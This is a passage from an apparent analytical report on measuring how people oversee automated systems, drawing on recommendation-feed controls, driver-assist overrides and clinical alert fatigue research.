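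The evaluator should report the share of miles driven with each aid on, and look at the weeks before drivers turned an aid off. A burst of warnings on roads with worn markings would suggest that the aid was a nuisance. The count also depends on whether the car remembers the setting. A driver who dislikes speed warnings will produce an override on every trip if the warnings come back on each time the car starts, but only one in several years if the setting is permanent.

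### Using road tests to estimate errors

Owners' logs don't record how many errors a system made, but professional road tests can provide an estimate. A tester drives a set route, steps in only when safety requires it, and writes down why. InsideEVs' *Man Goes On Road Trip In Tesla* reports that recent work by the American motoring organisation AAA suggests drivers still have to step in regularly in real traffic.

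Comparing how often owners take over with how often testers have to intervene gives an upper limit on the share of errors that owners catch. If testers had to intervene for safety once every 10 miles, and owners on the same roads took over for any reason once every 25 miles, the owners would catch at most 40% of the errors. The real share would be lower, since some of their takeovers would be for comfort or to reach an exit.

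The comparison works only if both groups drove on similar roads, in similar traffic, with the same software. Matching the software is the hardest. During the study of 14 new Autopilot drivers, the cars ran 12 different versions of Tesla's operating system.

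## Checking whether users can change the outcome: recommendation defaults

Unlike a driver, who sees the car change direction as soon as they turn the wheel, someone who presses "Not interested" on a recommended video can't see whether the service will now recommend fewer like it. The log records an override whether or not the button works, and people who decide that it does nothing will probably stop pressing it. An evaluator therefore has to find out whether the control works before drawing conclusions from how often people use it.

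### The defaults and the controls against them

Besides personalised ranking and autoplay, the most important default is the watch history, which the ranking system uses.

YouTube puts "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" in a menu on each recommended video and "Dislike" on the page where the video plays. To remove a video from their watch history, users have to find it on a separate page. YouTube also has a switch for autoplay. On Instagram, users can tap "Following" to see a *chronological feed* of posts from accounts they follow, newest first, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*. An override rate shouldn't combine uses of "Not interested" with switches to a chronological feed, because the first rejects one recommendation and the second rejects the ranking altogether.

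### Four reasons to leave a default alone

A user may leave a default alone because it suits them, because they don't know about the control, because using it takes too much effort, or because it does little. The log looks the same in all four cases, as it did for the households that kept their factory thermostat schedules for years. But each reason predicts a different result when somebody changes the conditions:

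| Reason | What an evaluator would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The default suits them | Few people switch even when a clear prompt makes both options equally easy |
| They don't know of the control | Use rises after people are shown it |
| It costs effort | Use rises when the control takes fewer steps |
| It does little | People try it and give up, and their feeds barely differ from those of people whose presses had no effect |

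Some evidence suggests that defaults suit people part of the time. *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (2021) surveyed 120 American users, who mostly said that autoplay and recommendations made them feel less in control. In design sessions with 13 users, people wanted more control when they had a specific purpose, such as cooking a recipe, but preferred to let the app decide when they wanted to relax. The same person may therefore want autoplay on at some times and off at others. These are stated preferences from small samples, so they can't show how many people keep autoplay on because they like it.

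Whether users know about the controls is easier to measure. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, surveyed 300 American adults and adjusted the results to match the age and sex of YouTube's users. About 94% knew of the "Dislike" button, but only 56% knew of "Not interested" and 35% of "Don't recommend channel". Among people who knew of "Not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% said they had used it to get rid of them. For people with unwanted recommendations, not knowing about the button seems to be a bigger obstacle than not wanting to use it.

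### Mozilla's audit of YouTube

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested whether YouTube's user controls change what it recommends. *Does this button work?* (2022) draws on 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. According to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to groups that differed in what the button did. In four groups, it sent YouTube one of the service's own signals: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or removal from the watch history. In the control group, it sent nothing.

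The control group matters because feeds change even when nobody presses the button. A topic may fade from someone's recommendations because it has become less popular, and without a comparison, researchers would wrongly attribute the change to the button.

After a volunteer rejected a video, the researchers paired it with each video that YouTube recommended to that person afterwards. They counted a pair as a *bad recommendation* if the two videos were too similar. Research assistants judged about 40,000 pairs, and a machine-learning model trained on their judgements estimated the rest. In the control group, about 2.3% of all pairs were bad. The effect of a button is the reduction compared with that group:

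share prevented = 1 − (bad rate with the button / bad rate in the control group)

"Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations and "Not interested" only 11%. These percentages come from pairs of videos that people judged, which an early version of the model had helped select because they were likely to be similar. Mozilla accepts that the absolute rates in this sample aren't typical but maintains that the comparisons between groups are valid. The comparisons may still understate the effect of a button that removes the most similar videos altogether, since the people judging the pairs would never see those videos.

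YouTube rejected the findings and, according to *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little*, said that Mozilla's method didn't take into account how the controls actually work. The objection has some merit for "Don't recommend channel". Going by its name, the button should only remove a channel, but Mozilla also counted similar videos from other channels as failures. If only videos from the rejected channel count, the button did better, though not perfectly. Those videos made up about 0.4% of later recommendations in the control group and 0.1% in the group whose button sent this signal. The objection is less convincing for "Not interested", because YouTube doesn't publish how its system uses that signal and users can't know what to expect.

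### What 2,757 users thought of the buttons

Mozilla also asked people about their attempts to control their recommendations. *‘Nothing changed’* covers 2,757 survey responses. Among respondents who had used YouTube's controls, 39.3% felt that their recommendations hadn't changed at all, 27.6% noticed a change, and 23.0% had mixed experiences. These percentages don't describe YouTube users in general, because the respondents had all chosen to install the extension and Mozilla assumes that many already had complaints.

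People also can't easily judge a button's effect. If the 43% reduction applied to the 2.3% baseline, someone who saw 100 recommendations would get about one that resembled a given rejected video instead of about two. Few people would notice that difference without a control group. Some respondents with mixed experiences said that unwanted videos had gradually returned, but the experiment found no significant weakening of the buttons' effect over time, and bad recommendations became rarer in later weeks. These respondents may have remembered the few videos that returned without knowing how many the buttons had prevented.

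The survey also found overrides that would not be included in a count of button presses. Responses included 224 mentions of avoiding certain videos, 184 of using the search bar to influence recommendations, and 73 of creating a separate account for certain videos. Similarly, someone who closes the app whenever a video ends has overridden autoplay without using the switch.

The audit also provides some evidence on whether people give more feedback when it takes less effort. YouTube's own controls take at least two clicks from a recommendation, and Mozilla's button took one. Volunteers who saw the new button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 in a group without it. People varied so much that this difference wasn't statistically significant. It became significant (50 against 23 per 1,000 videos) when the researchers excluded people who gave more than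 50 pieces of feedback, but selecting people by the outcome weakens the comparison. The new button was also more visible than YouTube's menu, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fewer clicks from the effect of reminding people that they can give feedback.

### Why test accounts found larger effects

Besides their survey, Liu and colleagues ran 140 automated YouTube accounts in August 2022, of which 139 completed the test. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four political or religious topics. This raised the topic's share of homepage recommendations to between 20% and 37% on average. The account then repeated one strategy 40 times, such as pressing "Not interested" whenever the topic appeared on the homepage.

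| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| "Dislike" | 12% | 45% (watched videos), 30% (recommended videos) |

"Not interested" was the least effective control in Mozilla's audit but the most effective here. The most obvious difference is the number of presses. A test account could press the button dozens of times on a single topic within a few hours, and watched nothing else during that time. Mozilla's volunteers pressed it when they chose and went on using YouTube. Liu and colleagues note that some volunteers may have watched more of what they had rejected, or also used YouTube's own buttons.

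The two studies also measured different things. The 88% figure covers only the homepage immediately after the last button press, while Mozilla's figures cover weeks and combine the homepage with the recommendations beside a video. Mozilla found the buttons less effective beside videos, and the test-account study found no significant effect there. YouTube seems to choose those recommendations largely based on the video that is playing.

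No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes. A plausible explanation for the reversal is that YouTube treats one "Not interested" as a weak hint and many on the same topic as a clear instruction. "Don't recommend channel" works more literally. After repeated use, hardly any videos from the rejected channels remained on the homepage, but other channels on the same topic still supplied 16% to 24% of the recommendations.

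The test accounts therefore show roughly what a very determined user could achieve, though each combination of topic and strategy rests on only five accounts and 50 homepage recommendations. Mozilla's figures are closer to what ordinary users achieve. An evaluator who wants to know whether users oversee a feed in practice should give more weight to Mozilla's figures, since few people will press one button 40 times in an evening.

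### How many people use the controls

Company logs show much lower rates of use than surveys do. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) collects internal company figures from US lawsuits against Meta and TikTok. Most became public through the plaintiffs' experts, and the companies say they haven't yet had a full opportunity to present their own evidence.

| Control | Default | Share of users |
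|---|---|---|
| TikTok daily screen-time limit | On | 77–91% |
| TikTok screen-time breaks | Off | About 1.5% |
| TikTok sleep reminders | Off | 0.7–1.8% |
| Instagram break reminders, teenagers | Off | 0.4% |
| Instagram "Not interested" | Used post by post | 0.029% |

The 0.029% figure covers November 2023 to April 2024. It can't be compared directly with the 83% in the YouTube survey, which is the share of people who had ever used a similar button, among those who knew about it and had unwanted recommendations. Chapman and Steinberg also don't say whether the 0.029% is a share of daily users or of everyone who used Instagram in those six months.

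The TikTok figures suggest that the default largely determines which tools people have on. The comparison is imperfect because a daily limit and a sleep reminder are different tools, and people may like one more than the other. But contentment is a poor explanation for the low use of the optional tools. In TikTok's own research, 20% to 59% of users wanted more tools for managing their time, and only 37% knew such tools existed. One of the plaintiffs' experts counted seven steps to change the settings.

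A protective default may not protect users even if they keep it on. Up to 91% of users kept TikTok's screen-time limit on, but it had little effect on how long young people watched. In TikTok's experiments, its screen-time tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends, while the heaviest tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent more than four hours a day on the app. Managers had approved the tools on condition that they cut time on the app by no more than 5%.

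TikTok's public reports are harder to use. The company told European regulators that 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered out hashtags or keywords by March 2025. Calculating a rate from that count would also require the number of people who could have used the filters.

### The right to a feed without profiling

European law gives users a stronger control than any of these buttons. As the European Commission explains, the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to let users turn off personalised content (Article 38). The Act also covers users' control over recommendations (Article 27) and prohibits manipulative design (Article 25).

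Public statements about how many people use the option usually don't include numbers. The Next Web's *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, from September 2026, calls European adoption "modest" but gives no figure. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that the Commission itself invited bids in August 2025 for research on how often users switch to a feed without profiling.

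Any such figure depends on whether the user's choice lasts. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil rights organisation, joined other groups in a complaint to the Irish regulator that Meta was breaching these articles. In September 2025 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in Amsterdam, arguing that Facebook and Instagram hid the option of a non-profiled feed, returned users to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section, and removed useful functions from the non-profiled feed.

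On 2 October 2025, a Dutch court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choices when they reopened the app or changed sections (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). The judges reasoned that moving around an app isn't a decision to return to profiling, and that having to choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue".

Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Judgment* (2026) upheld the order in March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta no longer contested the breach in that appeal, but said it still disagreed and would pursue the matter in separate proceedings. By May it had also taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, according to Bits of Freedom.

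A reset can greatly distort the figures. Suppose 1,000 people each open an app 200 times a month, and 100 of them choose the chronological feed once, on average halfway through the month. If the choice lasts for one session, the chronological feed accounts for 100 of 200,000 sessions, or 0.05%. If the choice persists, it accounts for about 10,000 sessions, or 5%. With the reset, the platform could report a share a hundred times smaller, even though the same people made the same choice.

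The Dutch change also gave Meta a way to measure this. Meta left about 4% of users on the old interface until at least mid-March, citing bugs. If it chose them more or less at random, it could compare the share of people using the unprofiled feed in each group. The comparison would show only the combined effect of making the option easier to reach and making the choice persist, because Meta did both at once.

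The appeal judges sided with Meta on one point. Bits of Freedom argued that a small downward arrow beside "For you" on Instagram's iPhone app didn't make the chronological feed easy enough to find. The judges thought it plausible that users would recognise the arrow as a common symbol for a menu. That may be enough for a preliminary ruling, but an evaluator could test this by asking a few dozen people to find the chronological feed and counting how many succeed.

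Australia is considering a more direct approach, which would require platforms to let users set a chronological feed as their default (Hutchinson, 2026, *Australia moves to enable algorithm opt-outs*). The Next Web reports that the draft law would also require platforms to prompt users to choose. A prompt would tell users about the option and remove most of the effort of switching, so if few switched after seeing one, it would be more reasonable to conclude that they prefer the ranked feed.

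### What "nearly everyone keeps it" can prove

Suppose a platform reports that 99.7% of its users keep personalised ranking on. Let *w* be the share of users who would prefer the alternative, *k* the share of those who know about the control, *e* the share of those who think it worth the effort, and *d* the share of those whose choice is still in force when the platform counts. The share using the alternative is:

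*s* = *w* · *k* · *e* · *d*

If 30% of users would prefer the alternative, 40% of those know how to get it, 25% of those switch, and 10% of those choices remain in effect, then *s* is 0.3%. It is also 0.3% if only 0.3% of users want the alternative and all of them get it and keep it. The platform's figure is accurate in both cases, but it shows only that few people currently use the alternative, not that the rest are satisfied.

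The Next Web reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Australian journalists that engagement can fall by up to 50% when people switch off ranking, and that satisfaction also falls sharply. If so, this control clearly has an effect. The fall in satisfaction also suggests that many people prefer the ranked feed to Instagram's chronological one, which he says fills up with posts from companies and publishers. They might still prefer a better alternative. Less time on the app isn't necessarily a loss to users. In a Meta survey across nine countries, cited by Chapman and Steinberg, 38% of respondents felt they had spent more time on Instagram than they would have liked.

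A platform could get a clearer answer by randomising the default. Suppose it gives half of new users the ranked feed and half the chronological one, and makes switching easy and permanent. If 5% leave the ranked feed and 10% leave the chronological one, roughly 85% would have kept whichever feed they started with. Slightly more people actively prefer the ranked feed (10%) than the chronological one (5%), but counting all 95% who kept the ranked feed as supporters would greatly overstate its support.

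### A four-part test for a control

An evaluator can check a control in the following order, using ordinary accounts and recruited users:

1. Does it exist? Look for it in every part of the service and on every device. In the Dutch case, Instagram's iPhone homepage passed and its Android homepage didn't. Record how many steps the control takes and which functions disappear when someone uses it.
2. Is it found? Give people a goal, such as seeing fewer gambling videos, without naming the control. Count how many find it within a few minutes. Asking whether they have heard of it will produce a more flattering answer.
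3. Does it work? Define an unwanted recommendation in advance. With the participants' consent, randomly assign some of them a button that sends nothing, and compare the feeds. Test a single press as well as repeated ones, and check the recommendations beside videos separately from the homepage.
4. Does it last? Close and reopen the app, move between sections, and sign in on another device. Repeat the check after a day, a week and a month, and after each update.

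If a control fails any of the four steps, low use isn't evidence that people accept the default. If it passes them all, the evaluator can ask a random sample of users to choose between the two settings, with neither preselected, and compare their choices with the settings of the platform's other users.

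## Finding out why users stop checking

A review may show that people let most errors through even when the override control works and they can find it. Telling them to pay more attention may not help, because people stop checking for several different reasons. A doctor who dismisses a needed warning may have been handling four other warnings at the time, may no longer read warnings at all, or may have learned that this kind is nearly always wrong. These causes need different remedies, and each leaves a somewhat different pattern in the logs.

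### What counts as alert fatigue

Hospitals often attribute high override rates to alert fatigue. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, includes elevated override rates in its definition of alert fatigue. This makes the reasoning circular, because the overrides are both the evidence of fatigue and what fatigue is supposed to explain.

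*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) searched 22 systematic reviews of alerts to doctors for a definition that could be used to detect alert fatigue. Only one review had such a definition, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Ten reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

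A high override rate doesn't show that users are fatigued, because the alerts may be poor, as most were in the Seoul emergency department. Fatigue is also a change over time, so a single rate can't show it.

Comparing types of alert gives a better clue to why users stop checking. Ray and colleagues argue that fatigued doctors would override every type at a similar rate. In the large outpatient study of drug alerts, doctors overrode interaction alerts less often than allergy or formulary alerts, but far fewer of their interaction overrides were appropriate. They may have underestimated the danger of drug interactions in particular. If so, stating that danger more clearly could help more than reducing the number of alerts.

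Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a significant, sustained fall from an established baseline in the rate of appropriate responses, after allowing for other influences. They describe this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

A hospital that adopts the measure should count needed and unneeded alerts separately. The Seoul doctors responded appropriately to 353 of 382 alerts. If they had dismissed every alert unread, they would have responded appropriately to 354, one more, but the share of needed warnings they heeded would have fallen from 46% to zero.

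The baseline is also a problem, because doctors who learned to click through warnings at their last hospital will do so from their first day at a new one, so their records there will show no decline.

### Alerts that are usually wrong

A good detector can still produce mostly false alarms if the problem is rare. Suppose 1% of cases have a problem, and the detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of normal cases. Out of 10,000 cases, 100 have a problem and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 normal cases, so only 90 of its 585 alerts, or about 15%, are right.

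In general, if *p* is the share of cases with a problem, *h* the share of problems flagged and *m* the share of normal cases flagged:

share of alerts that are right = *h*·*p* / [*h*·*p* + *m*·(1 − *p*)]

The same detector performs very differently as problems become rarer:

| Cases with a problem | Alerts per 10,000 cases | Correct alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,350 | 900 | 67% |
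| 1% | 585 | 90 | 15% |
| 0.1% | about 509 | 9 | 1.8% |

When 1% of cases are problems, making the detector more sensitive barely raises the share of alerts that are correct. Catching every problem instead of 90% would raise it from 15% to 17%. Cutting false flags from 5% of normal cases to 0.5%, while still catching 90% of problems, would raise it to 65%.

People notice when alerts are usually wrong. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a clinician at a Boston hospital often disagreed with the sepsis flag and didn't recall ever catching a new case because of it. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from monitors worn by patients, and 30 of those studies found mainly negative effects. Staff came to ignore alarms, including some that could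 signal a patient getting worse, and sometimes switched alarms off.

One possible mechanism is *probability matching*, in which people respond to a signal about as often as it has been right. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, suggest that this may explain how doctors treat alerts. It is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell real alerts from false ones, because every alert is then equally worth checking. A user who heeded a random 15% of the 585 alerts would catch about 14 of the 90 real problems and waste time on about 74 false alarms.

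An evaluator can check whether poor accuracy is the cause by comparing alert types. If it is, users will respond more to the types that have been more accurate, and their responses to an inaccurate type should recover gradually after someone fixes its rule.

### The same prompt, again and again

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. It can happen even when a prompt is right every time. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of permission prompts from AI coding agents, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that repeated exposure to browser warnings and security dialogues can reduce attention. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend, among other things, that tools not treat a user's repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect fatigue.

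The study by Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations against each other. *Cognitive overload* means people have too much information to sort the useful alerts from the useless ones. *Desensitisation* means they respond less to an alert the longer they have been receiving it. The data covered 112 primary care clinicians around New York from 2010 to mid-2013, who received about 1.3 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts.

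About a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders were repeats for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians' acceptance rates were 10% lower for every additional five percentage points of repeats. Habituation could explain this, but so could the fact that repeats are less informative. A doctor whose patient has refused a flu vaccine learns nothing new from the fourth reminder. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the first reminder, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. Many of those later overrides may have repeated the same sensible decision.

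The direct test of desensitisation tracked how often clinicians accepted six newly introduced reminders. Only the flu vaccination reminder showed an early peak in acceptance and then a drop, and later in the season more patients had presumably been vaccinated elsewhere. The result is weak evidence against desensitisation because it rests on six reminders and 46 clinicians. The clinicians also typically received over 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have been desensitised to the whole format before the new ones arrived. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study by Embi and Leonard in which the response rate to clinical trial recruitment alerts fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

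To separate habituation from uninformative repeats, an evaluator can look only at occasions when the prompt was right and count how often the user had seen it before. If users are habituating, they should check less the more often they have seen the prompt, even on these occasions. They should also check more for a while if the prompt's appearance changes but its content doesn't.

### Competing alerts and interruptions

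A software change at the University of California, Los Angeles, provides some of the best evidence on the number of alerts. *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022) studied one useful, non-interrupting alert that appeared when a patient's questionnaire suggested depression. It fired during 55,649 visits to 418 physicians over 41 months. The physician could add a diagnosis, open guidance, or record that the patient was already in treatment or had declined it.

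At first, physicians responded to the depression alert in 50% to 60% of visits each month. In June 2019 the average number of other alerts in those visits doubled, from 0.6 to 1.2. Responses to the depression alert then declined gradually over many months, although the alert hadn't changed. The decline began before a major software upgrade that November and the pandemic shutdown in March 2020.

The number of alerts a physician had seen recently mattered more than the number on the screen:

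| Alerts seen in the previous 90 days | Adjusted chance of a response |
|---|---|
| Under 125 | 39% |
| 125–333 | 42% |
| 334–720 | 32% |
| Over 720 | 20% |

The adjusted chance of a response fell only from 35% with no competing alerts in the same visit to 30% with three or more. The pattern held when Murad and colleagues compared each physician with the same physician at other times, so it doesn't just reflect differences between conscientious and careless doctors. But recent exposure rose over the months, so some other gradual change could have contributed. The study would also count it as no response if a physician treated the patient without touching the alert.

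In New York, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, while the number of patients or visits a year made no difference. Ancker and colleagues take this as evidence that the amount of work matters less than its complexity. But annual totals are a crude measure of workload, since a doctor with few patients may still be rushed on a particular afternoon, and the researchers had no data on time pressure or interruptions.

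Two other studies they cite give more direct evidence. Baseman and colleagues ran a randomised trial of public health messages and found that each extra message a week lowered recipients' odds of remembering the content by 41%. In a chart review of patients on the blood thinner warfarin, the only factor linked with inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that appeared at the same time.

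The wider literature is less consistent. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a review of 60 articles, found that acceptance fell as the number of alerts per care provider rose, but that studies of alert frequency contradicted each other. Researchers had tested only 12 of the review's 75 factors in intervention studies.

The timing of alerts may matter as much as their number. An alert that appears when a doctor opens a patient's record interrupts the task the doctor opened it for. "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal," one clinician says in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026).

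If overload or interruption is the cause, the same person should respond better on quiet days than on busy ones, and at natural breaks than in the middle of a task. A user who responds just as poorly on a quiet day probably has another problem, or one that has built up over months, as in Los Angeles.

### Complacency after long reliable service

People tire of alerts that come too often, but they also struggle to keep watching a reliable machine that rarely needs them. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, and then depend on a person to watch the automation. That person must stay alert while almost nothing happens, which people can't do well for much more than half an hour. They must also take over in the hardest situations, with skills that have faded from lack of practice. *The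 Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe, 2025) argues that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for people.

A 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh is the classic demonstration of complacency. Volunteers in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others. The first group caught about a third of the failures that the system missed, and the second group caught about four-fifths. The difference disappeared when volunteers only had to watch the gauges.

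That last result is central to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey. They found that complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A driver who only has to watch the road may do better than one who is also following directions and talking to a child in the back seat.

Giving a supervisor as little as possible to do may also cause problems. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when the workload is low, leaving less available when something goes wrong. This seems to conflict with the results of the volunteers who did best with only the gauges to watch, but their sessions were much shorter than a night shift or a day's drive.

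A missed failure doesn't prove complacency, either. Someone with three tasks can't watch one of them continuously. If they glance at a gauge every 30 seconds and each fault is visible for 10 seconds, they will catch only a third of the faults, however conscientious they are. To call them complacent, an evaluator has to show that they looked less often than they should have.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts this by calculating the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation and how much performance suffers when people depart from it. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently. But they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them less efficient.

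If users become complacent, a product's logs should show their catch rate falling as the run without errors gets longer, especially when they are also doing something else. The catch rate should recover after they notice a failure, then decline again. Some drivers in the Volvo trial grew more distracted, which is consistent with this pattern, and people who supervise AI agents through long sessions face similar conditions.

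### Errors that hardly ever occur

People also miss rare things when no automation is involved. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that it also affects trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking for hazards.

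*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, whereas the signal in older vigilance studies appeared briefly and then vanished. Supervising a car is more like the task in those vigilance studies. Reviewing a permission prompt is more like reading a mammogram, because a user who misses an error had time to find it.

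Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe a leading explanation based on two thresholds, the amount of evidence a person needs before deciding that something is a target and the time they search before giving up. When targets are rare, people require more evidence. Earlier research has consistently found that this higher threshold, not a loss of sensitivity, causes most of the extra misses. Some misses may also come from motor habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who keep pressing "absent" can begin to press it too soon.

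Feedback seems to strengthen the shift. In several experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, including one on road hazards, the effect appeared only when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. After many confirmed "nothing there" answers, people come to expect nothing. Users of consumer products get lopsided feedback, because they see that most unchecked outputs cause no trouble but seldom find out about the errors they missed.

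*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. Sixty people searched for a T among Ls 1,420 times each, with no feedback. The target was present in 10% of the trials for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the trials, the screen asked whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect.

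The causal chain is less certain than the title implies. Researchers can't randomly assign people to daydream, and one of the statistical comparisons favoured a model in which rare targets didn't increase mind wandering at all. But the finding shows that the effect can occur without feedback. Both explanations may be right, under different conditions.

Response times differ between the two. People searching for rare targets generally decided faster that nothing was there, but those whose minds had wandered took longer. Very quick approvals suggest that a user is giving up the search early, while slow approvals with many missed errors suggest that the user was thinking about something else. A stricter criterion should lower both the false override rate and the catch rate. If only the catch rate falls, the user has become worse at telling good outputs from bad.

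### The cost of stepping in

Some users see the error and let it pass because correcting it is too much trouble. Dismissing a drug alert takes a click or two, while heeding it may mean choosing another drug and explaining the change to the patient. Rejecting an AI agent's action can mean working out an alternative. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish between rejecting a single action and rejecting the agent's whole approach, because users may object to only one.

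Few experiments isolate the effect of effort. Mozilla's one-click button on YouTube was also easier to see, so its results can't separate the effects of effort and visibility. In one study from the review of 60 articles, doctors accepted more alerts once the software stopped them from closing the record without responding. That study covered only 179 alerts, and it made alerts harder to ignore rather than easier to heed.

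Logs can sometimes show that a user noticed a problem and didn't act. The user may open the details of a warning, start to edit an order and then restore it, or reject an action and approve the same one a minute later. A sudden rise in overrides after a designer removes a step from the correction process is further evidence, since making errors easier to correct wouldn't help a user who hadn't noticed them.

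### The case that neglect is rational

People who ignore poor alerts may be making good use of their time. Let *q* be the chance that an alert is right, *H* the harm that a correct response would prevent, and *C* the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile if:

*q*·*H* > *C*

Checking an alert that is right 15% of the time is worthwhile only if the harm it could prevent is at least 6.5 times the effort of checking. For an alert that is right 1.8% of the time, the harm has to be about 57 times the effort. A typical clinician in New York received roughly 5,200 reminders and drug alerts a year, so spending even 30 seconds on each would add up to about 43 hours.

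Clinicians often describe their behaviour in this way. One in the Boston interviews found false positives tolerable "for things that are more serious". Another, in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, said the hospital's alerts weren't effective, so staff didn't rely on them and there was "no fatigue involved". That hospital might have a very high override rate without any tired users.

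Even the low-prevalence effect is partly optimal under signal detection theory. Someone who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting misses and false alarms equally, should report a target only when the evidence favours it by more than (1 − *p*)/*p* to 1, where *p* is the share of cases with a target. That threshold is 1 to 1 when *p* is 50% and 99 to 1 when it is 1%. Suppose a searcher with a sensitivity, *d′*, of 2 checks 10,000 cases, 100 of which have a target. The searcher would miss 16 targets and raise about 1,570 false alarms with the 1-to-1 threshold, but would make far fewer mistakes in total with the 99-to-1 threshold, missing 90 targets and raising about 5 false alarms. A strict criterion is a failure only if misses are much worse than false alarms, as they usually are in cancer screening.

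The argument is limited in medicine and driving, where the user does the checking but someone else may be harmed if it isn't done. A doctor who skips a check saves 30 seconds but puts the patient at risk, so neglect can be rational for the user and still be bad oversight.

People also depart from the calculation in ways that don't seem rational. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites work by Wickens and Dixon and others showing that people may keep relying on a diagnostic aid when its reliability drops below about 75%, even if they would do better ignoring it. The warfarin study is also a problem for the rational account, because trivial warnings don't make a dangerous interaction any less dangerous, and a doctor short of time should ignore the trivial ones first.

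### Data that separate a choice from a lapse

An override log alone can't settle the question, but a few additional measurements would help.

| Measurement | If users choose not to check | If users have lost attention |
|---|---|---|
| Response by severity and by each alert type's record | Differs clearly | Nearly flat |
| Share of needed warnings among those dismissed and those heeded | Much lower among those dismissed | Similar in both |
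| A question straight after a dismissal about what the alert said | Most can answer | Many can't |
| Checking after the stakes rise or checking gets quicker | Rises soon | Changes little |
| Catch rate over a long session | Follows the system's reliability | Falls with time and recovers after a break |

None of these is decisive. Doctors in Alabama overrode alerts about life-threatening allergies almost as often as alerts about milder ones, which suggests they had stopped paying attention. But few of the alerts about life-threatening allergies exactly matched the recorded allergy, so doctors might reasonably have concluded that the severity label meant little. Evidence from incentives is also ambiguous. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that rewards reduced the low-prevalence effect, which could mean that people had been saving effort or that a reward helps them concentrate.

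The second row of the table is most useful when reviewers have judged both the alerts that people heeded and those they dismissed. In Seoul, 13 of the 21 alerts that doctors heeded were relevant (62%), compared with 15 of the 355 they dismissed (4%), excluding six undecided cases among the 382. The doctors were evidently choosing which alerts to heed, even though they dismissed more than half of the relevant ones.

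Choice and lapse can also occur together. In Los Angeles, the odds that a physician responded to an alert were about twice as high for a depression score of 20 as for a score of 5, which suggests that physicians were using judgement. But the same physicians responded less after months with more alerts, even though their patients' depression was no less serious. To find out how much this drop in responses mattered, researchers would have to check how many of the patients whose alerts went unanswered were treated anyway.

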